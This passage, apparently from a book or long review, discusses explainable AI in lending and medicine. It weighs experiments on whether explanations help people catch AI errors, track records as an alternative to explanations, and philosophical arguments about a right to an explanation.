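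Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit questions in words, whereas with visual puzzles students have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. That fits the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check, since a student can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question. But an explanation of a visual puzzle may also give a rule, such as each row having one more shape than the last, which a student could check by counting. It is not clear from the hypothesis why this should be so much harder than checking a logical argument.

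Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. Fok and Weld had classified that study's explanations for logic questions as not allowing verification. Students who read them did no better than the AI alone, as the hypothesis predicts, but students who read the language model's explanations of the same questions did much better. The language model's explanations may have been easier to check or just clearer, but nobody measured how much effort it took to check either set. Unless researchers measure that effort separately, almost any result can fit the hypothesis. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the difficulty themselves.

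Being able to check an answer is also not enough when there are more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into a thousand categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, so they rely on it equally well. The one who is right 80 per cent of the time unaided will reach 82 per cent with the AI, and the one who is right 50 per cent of the time will reach only 55 per cent.

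### Explanation or evidence?

If checking is what matters, people might do better with the underlying evidence than with an explanation of the AI's reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third group got neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

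Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported relying on the documents for 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than on anything else, and all but three opened at least one document.

The explanations did save people some reading. In the group without them, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. People who read less did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. An explanation can guide readers to the evidence. The one for the windmill verdict, for example, quoted a passage saying that a turbine on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it, and a reader who doubted this could look for the sentence in the document.

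Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they improved decisions. An earlier trial of the design suggests that the effect could be large. When participants in that trial were asked only whether each claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make participants consider the AI's verdict. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the documents less. This association was weak, but it suggests that evidence may help least the people who are most likely to accept a wrong answer.

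Sources may also reassure people who never read them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People over-relied less when sources were listed, or when the explanation of a wrong answer contained visible contradictions. Warren and colleagues note that participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and suspect that the sources helped partly because they looked credible. The researchers who ran the experiment had vetted these sources, but trusting unvetted ones without reading them could lead people astray.

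### What a loan officer can check

No explanation can make a prediction about repayment as easy to check as the solution to a maze. As Fok and Weld point out, people's future behaviour depends partly on things that neither the AI nor the decision-maker can see. A loan officer who understands every step that led to a score of 0.78 still cannot verify that the applicant would default.

The officer can, however, check what went into the prediction. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a serious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think this seldom works, because a system can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, or right for a reason that sounds silly. The applicant from abroad, whose blank credit history the model counted as zero months, is an example of the first problem. "Short credit history" is a sensible reason to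 refuse a loan, so an officer who reads it will probably agree with the model. If the screen instead showed "credit history: blank, counted as zero months", which is equally faithful to the model, the officer could see the mistake at once.

### Can a clinician decide well without an explanation?

McCradden and Stedman, who write about AI and accountability in medicine, argue that a clinician can make a sound decision without relying on an explanation of the AI's output. Suppose a system warns that a patient is developing sepsis. The doctor examines the patient, orders blood tests and starts treatment. If someone later questions the decision, the doctor can defend it by describing the symptoms, the test results and the risk of waiting. Explaining how the software weighed the patient's heart rate would add little to that defence.

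The experiments give this view some support. If explanations rarely help people recognise wrong advice, requiring clinicians to consult one before acting would do little for patients. But this view holds only if clinicians can reach a sound judgement with the AI's answer in front of them. Having other evidence is not enough if the advice changes how they interpret it. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had each patient's case to read, and a biased model still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

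Defenders of explanation can reply that the methods tested in the experiments (word highlights, marked X-rays and a language model's prose) may not give people any understanding. If so, the results are little guide to what a real explanation could do. The puzzle experiments give this reply some support, since the students became more confident without becoming more accurate, as one would expect if they only felt that they understood. Students who read the language model's explanations of those puzzles rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5, not far below the 4.4 from students whose accuracy on the logic questions had improved so much.

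If a "real" explanation just means one that works, no experiment could count against the reply. Its defenders would need a separate test of understanding. They could ask participants to predict the AI's answers to new cases, then see whether those who predict well also catch more of its errors.

Some evidence already counts against the more ambitious form of the reply. Fok and Weld cite two studies that found no significant difference between how well people decided with interpretable models and with post hoc explanations. A lack of faithfulness cannot explain that result, because interpretable models do not have that problem. The users may not have understood what they saw, but even someone who understood exactly how a model weighs mileage and age would not know from that what a particular car is worth.

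## When can evidence of reliability replace an explanation?

If explanations rarely help people notice a model's mistakes, an organisation might do better to show that the model makes few of them. Passengers board aircraft and patients take pills on that basis. Several philosophers argue that people should likewise use opaque AI systems without an explanation once somebody has tested them well enough. Whether they are right depends on what the tests measured and how closely the next case resembles those tested.

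### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on this history to argue that doctors should prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one they can explain. In Buijsman's summary of the argument, less accurate systems harm patients by missing diseases or leading to unnecessary tests, and doctors have a duty to prevent harm. Demanding an explanation would also hold AI to a standard that medicine often fails to meet.

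Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors badly. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not. In both cases, measured outcomes were a better guide than the theory.

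London limits his claim to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. An engineer can explain why a bridge will carry a load, so it is reasonable to expect an explanation. Lending is more like medicine, because nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which borrowers will default.

In the comparison with drugs, it also matters who does the testing. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) attributes people's trust in drugs to clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. People would not trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator had no interest in their safety. When a lender measures and publishes its own model's accuracy, no comparable institution oversees the testing.

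Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone could understand this formula, and would trust it less as a result. But the example also shows that an explanation can help expose a flaw, since someone who read the formula would find the rule about sports cars at once, while someone who studied the results would find it only if they had thought to record what each patient drove.

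Buijsman links the case for doing without explanations to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. In a criminal trial, the usual example, a court sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the verdict is still justified if the court followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. By the same reasoning, a lender whose system is usually right could justify refusing someone who would have repaid. But trials reach the right result often enough partly because the accused can see the evidence and appeal, so the example supports opaque systems less than it seems to.

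### What counts as reliable

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. An algorithm is reliable if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if none of them can follow its calculation.

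They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects something real or comes only from a simplification in the model. They can examine how earlier versions and similar systems performed, and they can ask experts to assess the system. For dose-AI, this might mean checking its doses against established calculations, varying its assumptions, reviewing its use at other hospitals and consulting oncologists.

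Expert assessment can outweigh an excellent test score. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network's AUC was 0.954, where 1 is a perfect score. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still classes the system as unreliable. Buijsman explains that this is because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

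Computational reliabilism is therefore more demanding than an accuracy test, but it depends on some knowledge of the system. Experts could reject the face classifier because they knew that it used faces. If a company had reported the same score for a system with thousands of undisclosed inputs, experts would have had much less basis for objecting. An organisation that offers evidence of reliability instead of an explanation should at least disclose what information the system uses.

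Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation software can solve the problem of opacity. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. A lender can test the second program by changing an applicant's file and checking whether the explanation still predicts what the model does. But that test is evidence of reliability, so Durán and Jongsma are right that post hoc explanations also depend on a track record. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second program to explain it.

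Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies doctors in believing a result, but that doctors still have to work out whether to act on it. This is a weaker claim than the one Buijsman attributes to them, which is that a reliable system is acceptable for use in high-risk settings.

### Does the tool need an explanation, or the decision?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who demand interpretability usually want it as a means to another goal, such as fairness (summarised in Pedeferri, 2021, *Against Interpretability*). If there is another way to reach that goal, the demand for interpretability is much weaker.

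According to Buijsman, Krishnan applies this argument to three goals. People who want a reason to believe an output can rely on the system's record. People who want to prevent discrimination can compare outcomes between groups and correct the model, without knowing how it reached each answer. And when a doctor disagrees with a system, Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system used.

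Her second argument is the strongest, because a pattern of discrimination may be invisible in any single explanation. But comparing outcomes works only for groups that somebody has recorded, and it cannot show whether the lender discriminated against a particular applicant. Buijsman rejects the third argument because, in experiments, showing people lists of important features did little to improve their decisions. That is a fair objection to Krishnan's remedy, but much explanation software produces the same kind of list.

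Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. People don't have to explain every decision they make. An accurate weather forecast wrongs no one if it is unexplained, although meteorologists might learn something from an explanation. But refusing someone a loan requires an explanation, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

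Robbins is therefore stricter than London about some decisions. If a decision requires an explanation, he would not let an opaque machine-learning system make it, though an organisation could still automate it with rules that people had written. He also questions the demand for explainable AI, because an explanation of a refusal is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, he argues, programmers could write those considerations into the software.

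In this last step, Robbins considers only opaque learning and handwritten rules, and overlooks interpretable models. A lender may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations and that race is not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. It can train an interpretable model on past loans to learn those weights, then read them from the model.

His main point still holds despite the objection, and it suggests considering the stakes before asking for an explanation. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) wants doctors to have both thorough testing and a post hoc explanation, but accepts opacity when the stakes are low. Her example is an algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital that scores knee arthritis to help sort patients whom general practitioners have referred for a scan. She would not, however, accept an unexplained recommendation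 to remove both of a patient's breasts.

### Three substitutes

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as ways to hold an AI system accountable. People can also sometimes check an individual answer without knowing how the system found it. The table shows what each substitute for explanation requires.

| Substitute | Example | What it needs | What it leaves open |
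|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical track record | An aircraft landing system that has fewer incidents than human pilots | A clear measure of success and enough results to count | Whether one particular decision was wrong |
| Formal guarantee | An encryption method with a mathematical proof of security | An exact statement of both the problem and the solution | Whether that statement covers everything people care about |
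| Check of the individual answer | A proof that a computer has verified line by line | A dependable test that is easier than finding the answer | Whether the system's next answer will be right |

A track record suits problems where people can define success in advance and can accept some failures while they wait to count them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this to strict liability, under which someone who causes an injury is liable whether or not they acted wrongly. Statistics cannot establish who was to blame for a single decision. A lender whose model is right 92 per cent of the time cannot use that figure to prove it was right about a particular applicant.

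A formal guarantee covers every case, including untested ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call it the gold standard where it is available. They note that people accept a lottery as fair because it follows a fixed process, although nobody can fully explain how the winning number came up. A lender could design a model and prove that its score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. The proof would rule out one kind of absurd result for every applicant, but would not show that 0.78 was the right score for any of them.

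The clearest examples of checking an individual answer come from mathematics. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, so nobody has to know how the AI found the proof. An AI system that got 99 proofs wrong for every one it got right would still be useful, because the checking program would reject the 99. People do have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

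An engineer who only needs a theorem to be correct can use it even if nobody understands why it is true, but a mathematician who hopes to apply the idea behind the proof to another problem needs that understanding.

Few decisions about people allow a check like this. When a lender refuses an applicant, no test can show whether the applicant would have defaulted. A formal guarantee can cover only part of the decision, so a lender that wants to do without an explanation has to rely mostly on its track record.

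### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know how often each outcome occurs, from uncertainty, where they do not. An insurer faces risk when it covers an ordinary house against fire, because it has records of many similar houses, but uncertainty when it covers something so new that no records of anything similar exist. A track record is evidence about risk, so it becomes less useful the less a case resembles past ones.

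Software can give two loan applicants the same score even when the evidence for one score is much weaker. Suppose both applicants are given a 0.78 probability of repaying. The first closely resembles 10,000 earlier borrowers, of whom 7,800 repaid, so the lender has observed that frequency. The second has just arrived from a country where none of the lender's earlier customers had lived, so the score comes from applying a pattern to someone unlike the people it was based on. The software can still compare the second score precisely with the lender's threshold of 0.80, but the comparison assumes that the probability is right, and the lender does not have the evidence to tell whether this applicant meets the threshold.

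Understanding causes can help when there are no frequencies to rely on. Engineers can be confident in the first bridge of a new design because they know how its materials behave under load. But a SHAP chart for the second applicant would not provide that kind of understanding, because it describes the model and not what makes people repay. At best, it might show that the score depends on a blank field. The lender might learn more by contacting the applicant's previous bank or starting with a smaller loan.

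### When past results apply to the next case

Suppose a model was right in 920 of its last 1,000 cases. Relying on it for the next one is reasonable only if four conditions hold.

- People can measure the outcome. Otherwise, the 920 may show only that the model agreed with whoever labelled the cases.
- Someone learns how the cases turned out, soon enough to correct the model and without missing a whole class of them.
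- Conditions are stable, so that the next case is like the earlier ones.
- People can tolerate the errors and reverse most of them. The model was wrong 80 times, and its record does not show which of the next cases it will get wrong.

The first three conditions resemble those under which Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition. The fourth concerns what happens when that trust proves misplaced.

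An organisation can limit the harm by building a track record in stages. Suppose a clinic introduces an AI system that prescribes acne creams. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the prescriptions after the system issues them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. As the record grows, the clinic relies more on it and less on checking each prescription.

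How much could the first 100 patients show? If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. If they found none in 500, the upper limit would fall to 0.6 per cent. A 3 per cent rate may be tolerable for an acne cream that a patient can stop using, but would be alarming for chemotherapy. The doctors' approval also shows only that they agree with the prescription. Someone would have to follow up the patients to learn whether their skin improved.

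Lenders find the feedback condition harder to meet. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 644 of them repay. The lender knows that 92 per cent of its loans were good, but not how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid, so the share of all its decisions that were right could be anywhere from 64.4 to 94.4 per cent. It could learn more by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. By its own figures, lending to 100 applicants who scored 0.78 would cost about 10,000, which may be a reasonable price for learning whether those scores are accurate.

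### Rare events

Suppose a company's driverless taxis have covered 300 million miles, mostly on city streets, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Several of the cars then drive into a closed section of freeway where people are working. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the cars from freeways until the company shows that they handle closures safely.

The record and the ban are compatible. The 300 million miles are good evidence about injury crashes on city streets. But closed freeways are rare, so mistakes there would hardly affect the average. Even if the cars had handled 150 closures correctly, they might still, by the formula above, get one in fifty wrong. The regulator can decide that it needs more evidence about freeways without waiting for an injury or rejecting the evidence from city streets.

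Very severe outcomes can also be too rare to measure. If human drivers averaged one fatal crash every 100 million miles, driverless cars that were equally safe would average three in 300 million miles. They would still have about a 5 per cent chance of having none, so even a perfect record over that distance would leave some doubt about whether they were safer.

A company can gather evidence about rare events faster by staging them on a test track or in a simulation, but only if someone has thought of them. When something unexpected happens, engineers need an explanation of the cars' behaviour that identifies the fault and helps them find other situations in which it could occur.

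### Changed populations

A model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95 per cent of applicants with domestic credit histories and 60 per cent of those with foreign ones. While one applicant in twenty has a foreign history, its overall accuracy is about 93 per cent. If the lender opens branches where three in ten applicants have a foreign history, its accuracy there will be 84.5 per cent. A customer who reads the original figure in an advertisement has no way to know that the model is less accurate at those branches.

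Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine partly because it may prevent a model from working well in new settings. But an explanation will not always reveal that a model is unsuited to a new hospital. The most direct test is to try the model on that hospital's own patients before doctors rely on it.

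Users may also be slow to notice when a system becomes less reliable. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people who had seen only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy dropped.

Using a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who did not need intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

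London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, which was the task it had learned, and that a hospital should use a system only for tasks on which somebody has tested it. This is good advice, but following it requires noticing that deciding whom to treat is a different task from predicting who will die. People can spot the problem in a readable model before it harms anyone, whereas a track record for the new task might reveal it only after patients had died.

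### Contested goals

Sometimes people cannot agree on what should count as an error. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups say they are putting safety first.

Suppose the algorithm flags 100 babies, 30 of whom would develop an infection. Treating all 100 gives 70 babies antibiotics they do not need. Waiting means 30 babies start treatment only once they are ill. Even if the algorithm is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy cannot show which policy is better. To report an "error rate" for either policy, a hospital would first have to decide how to compare a late treatment with an unnecessary one.

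Holm (2023) makes a similar point about individual patients in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. His imagined patient, Hannah, might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something that matters greatly to her. However accurate a system is, its prediction alone cannot determine which treatment is best for her. Holm also thinks that patients who share in such decisions need to know why a system recommends a treatment, but that is a claim about what doctors owe them.

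Neither evidence of reliability nor an explanation of the model would settle a disagreement about goals. Babic and colleagues argue that when a model allocates scarce organs, people need moral reasons for the resulting distribution. A hospital could explain exactly how the model ranked two patients and still have no answer for someone who thinks the younger patient should have ranked higher.

### Accurate tools and accurate decisions

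Even when all four conditions hold, an organisation may have measured the tool's accuracy when it should have measured the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Buijsman makes this point in reply to London and the others, accepting for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. In most high-stakes settings, a person reviews the output, so a less accurate tool could lead to better decisions if its explanations helped the reviewer catch more of its mistakes.

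Suppose a lender must choose between two tools for 1,000 applications. An opaque tool is right 92 per cent of the time, and its reviewer catches 10 per cent of its errors. An explainable tool is right 88 per cent of the time, and its reviewer catches 40 per cent. Each reviewer also mistakenly changes 1 per cent of its tool's correct answers.

| Per 1,000 applications | Opaque tool | Explainable tool |
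|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 80 | 120 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 8 | 48 |
| Errors that remain | 72 | 72 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Wrong decisions | 81.2 | 80.8 |

The tool that looked clearly better now produces slightly more wrong decisions. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but the four-point advantage in accuracy has disappeared.

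Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result. If explanations raised the reviewer's catch rate only to 30 per cent, the explainable tool would leave 92.8 wrong decisions and would clearly be worse. The experiments on people deciding with AI suggest a real risk that explanations would help less than the example assumes. It assumes that they make the reviewer four times as good at catching errors, but even on the law-school logic questions, where explanations helped a lot, the share of errors that students corrected did not double.

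The size of the accuracy gap matters just as much. On tabular data, the accuracy of simple models is often within about a percentage point of that of opaque ones. If the explainable tool were right 91 per cent of the time, a reviewer would need to catch only about 20 per cent of its errors for the two together to match the opaque tool. An organisation should therefore find out how much accuracy it would lose by using an explainable tool before it debates whether an explanation is worth the loss.

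The lender's third option, using the opaque tool without a reviewer, should worry anyone who defends explanations by their outcomes. The tool makes 80 errors on its own, fewer than either tool makes with a reviewer. If all errors cost the same, the lender would do best to remove the reviewer, but the reviewer may still be worth having if some errors cost more than others. Suppose each of the eight errors the reviewer catches would have cost 5,000, and each correct answer the reviewer overturns costs 1,000. The reviewer then saves the lender 40,000 and costs it 9,200.

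Buijsman's second argument is that explanations can improve later decisions after a mistake, by helping people challenge the reasoning behind the decision and helping developers correct it. Suppose an explanation leads engineers to a fault that causes 20 of the explainable tool's 120 errors per 1,000 applications. Repairing the fault reduces the tool's errors to 100, and with the same reviewer 69 wrong decisions remain. The opaque tool would still leave 81.2 wrong decisions if nobody could find its faults.

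People can find some faults without an explanation. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Anyone who saw where it happened could guess that the moon's shape and colour caused the mistake. He expects many faults to be subtler, but admits that the hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little to change a neural network except retrain it. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people challenge a system by suggesting a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal. Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque system's current line is, so it is hard to show why another would be better.

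Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite all these difficulties, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. Experiments can therefore settle the dispute about outcomes, provided they measure the decisions people make with the system. Objections based on what people are owed would remain, and Buijsman would prefer to give AI a different role in the decision.

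Medical researchers already run such experiments. Gerdes describes the first randomised trial of AI-supported breast-cancer screening, in which Lång and colleagues found that the AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44.3 per cent. They concluded that the procedure was safe. Because they tested the whole screening procedure, including the people in it, their evidence is less open to Buijsman's objection than evidence from a test of the software alone would be.

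A lender could run a similar trial by randomly assigning applications to officers using either the opaque tool or the explainable one, then comparing how many of the resulting loans defaulted. It would also have to lend to a random sample of the applicants each group wanted to refuse. Otherwise, the officers who refused the most applicants might appear to have made the best decisions.

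## What is owed to the person a decision affects?

Suppose the lender runs that trial and finds that its officers make better decisions with the opaque tool. If only outcomes matter, the lender should use it. A refused applicant may still feel entitled to a reason, even if the refusal was correct. Several philosophers and lawyers agree that the applicant is entitled to one, but they give different grounds, and the grounds determine what the lender has to explain. On some grounds, the lender could simply describe the system's purpose and performance, while on others it has to explain this particular refusal.

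### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases a moral right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules in advance so that they can pursue their goals under them, for example by saving before they apply for a loan. After a decision, they need to be able to put their case and get mistakes corrected. She argues that this interest is morally important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, that opacity seriously threatens it, and that explanations protect it without imposing too great a burden. These explanations cover how the rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules.

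This argument clearly applies to a benefits office. It applies less well to a private lender, because a refused applicant can apply to another lender, although that helps little if most lenders buy their scores from the same company.

According to Buijsman's summary, Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that people need explanations to keep their autonomy, meaning the ability to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Two towns could have lenders who make exactly the same decisions, but in the first town residents know what lenders look for and can act on it, while in the second lenders give no reasons for approvals or refusals. On this view, people in the second town lack something important even if every refusal there is correct.

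A lender could meet part of this demand without explaining any individual decision. Buijsman discusses proposals that organisations publish a system's goals, performance, biases and complaints procedures. This would help people plan and let them object to the system as a whole. But a system can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one person, who could not show this from the published information. Contesting past mistakes, which is part of self-advocacy, therefore requires information about the individual case.

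### Reasons for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar observes that institutions increasingly use computational systems to govern people, including by setting and enforcing the rules they live under. He argues that this new power is permissible only if those who hold it have proper authority and use legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether these conditions are met, which they can do only if the powerful explain how they decide.

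The institution owes this duty to the community, not to the refused applicant. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports that Lazar is not concerned with whether individuals understand their own outcomes. An accuracy figure alone would not satisfy him, because the institution also has to show that its training data are suitable evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Auditors could check this on a sample of files, and the applicant might never receive an explanation.

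Jocelyn Maclure appeals to public reason, the idea that those who exercise power over people must justify it with reasons that citizens with different beliefs could all accept. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) sets out his argument in order to reject it. Maclure accepts that human decision-makers are often opaque too, but courts and review bodies make up for this by demanding reasons and testing them. He thinks nothing comparable exists for opaque AI, because nobody can translate its code into reasons in ordinary language. He therefore wants the law to require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

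Da Silva replies that this can mean two things. If people are entitled to know how the AI works, Maclure is asking for more than public reason has ever required in medicine. Clinical trials, safety regulators, funding reviews and professional guidelines give doctors good reasons to use treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands. If people are entitled only to know why an institution permits the AI, the same sources can supply the reasons, even when the system is opaque. He imagines a tool that stays safe and effective across varied groups of patients, although a SHAP analysis gives an odd account of what drives its recommendations. He would investigate the oddity but keep the tool on the market.

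The reply works well for lower-risk medical tools, which are Da Silva's main concern and which patients can usually decline. It is weaker when an institution denies someone something. Da Silva argues that opaque AI can meet a widely used standard for rationing health care, which requires public, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. A patient near the bottom of a waiting list could read why the hospital adopted the system, but their appeal would be about their own place on the list. The hospital would need to give some reason for that placement, though it might not have to explain the system's calculations.

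### Respect for the person

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue that a state treats someone as a rational agent by telling them why it is using its power against them in particular. This is the argument that most clearly requires an explanation of the individual decision. They imagine an official who refuses a claim for benefits and, instead of saying why, explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how she guards against bias. Even if all of this is true, the claimant still doesn't know why the official refused the claim. A description of how engineers designed and trained an algorithm likewise doesn't tell a claimant why their claim was refused.

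Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that agencies may sometimes act on indirect reasons, such as the need to decide quickly, when the facts do not favour any option. This does not cover an agency that follows an algorithm because it is accurate, since that agency believes the facts do favour one answer. It acts on those facts without being able to tell the claimant what they are.

They conclude only that there is a moral objection to each use of an opaque prediction, which greater accuracy or speed can outweigh. They exempt predictions that people can verify for themselves, such as a match between two photographs of a face. Their argument is also about the state. A private lender does not use state power when it declines to lend, so its applicants have a weaker claim of this kind.

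### Is there a general right?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report other objections from Taylor and from Grote and Paulo. Taylor thinks that explanations of algorithms can miss what made the difference to a decision. Grote and Paulo doubt that most people have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use such explanations, and would prefer independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, as these institutions do for medicines.

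Huang and Grote object that such alternatives leave no role for the affected person. Grote is partly criticising his own earlier proposal. The objection seems right, because a regulator that approves a lender's model does not look at the blank field in one applicant's file, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice it.

The objection about cost is harder to assess because the cost depends on what the person wants to do. Someone who hopes to get a loan next year needs different information from someone who believes the lender was wrong to refuse them this year.

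### Recourse or contestability?

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a different decision next time, accepting that the first was correct. Contestability is the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by what has to change. Recourse applies when a rejected loan applicant would have defaulted and has to become someone who will repay. If the applicant would have repaid all along, only the decision has to change, and the applicant needs a way to contest it.

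The applicant from abroad who scored 0.78 had a blank credit history, which the lender counted as zero months. They could have got the loan with 2,000 less debt. Telling them this is useful as recourse, but if they follow the advice, they will spend 2,000 to make up for the lender's mistake.

A single explanation rarely helps someone both seek recourse and contest a decision. Huang and Grote point out that recourse depends on things people can change, such as savings, while the most useful facts for contesting a decision are often ones they cannot change, such as race or age. An applicant seeking recourse can also cooperate with a lender that wants reliable borrowers, whereas an applicant contesting a refusal is looking for a mistake that the lender may prefer to hide.

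### Two ways for a refusal to be correct

To show that a refusal was wrong, a person needs a standard for the right decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose two. One is the normatively correct decision, which is to lend exactly when $y=1$, where $y=1$ if the applicant would repay and $y=0$ if not. "Normative" here refers to the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, which need not be morally good.

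Nobody can observe $y$ in advance, so the second standard uses probability. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance that someone with features $x$ repays, and let $\tau$ be the decision threshold. The epistemically correct decision is to lend when $p(x)>\tau$. The lender does not know $p$ either, so in practice it lends when $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$, where $\hat p$ is its estimate of $p$ and $\tilde x$ is the applicant's file, which may contain mistakes.

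If a lender requires a 0.80 chance of repayment, refusing a hundred applicants whose true chance is 0.78 is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the 78 who would have repaid. The framework leaves out the complaint that 0.80 is too high, because Freiesleben and colleagues take the lender's threshold as given and look only for mistakes by the lender's own standards.

### An error somewhere nearby

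Explanation methods often reveal model behaviour that looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data, and it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344. A counterfactual search showed that it would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal was not necessarily wrong, even if the person's intuition about how lending should work is correct. Their counterexample has one feature, which equals the true chance of repayment, and a threshold of 0.5. The model's score is twice the feature until the feature reaches 0.5, and then it falls.

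| Feature and true chance | Model's score | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

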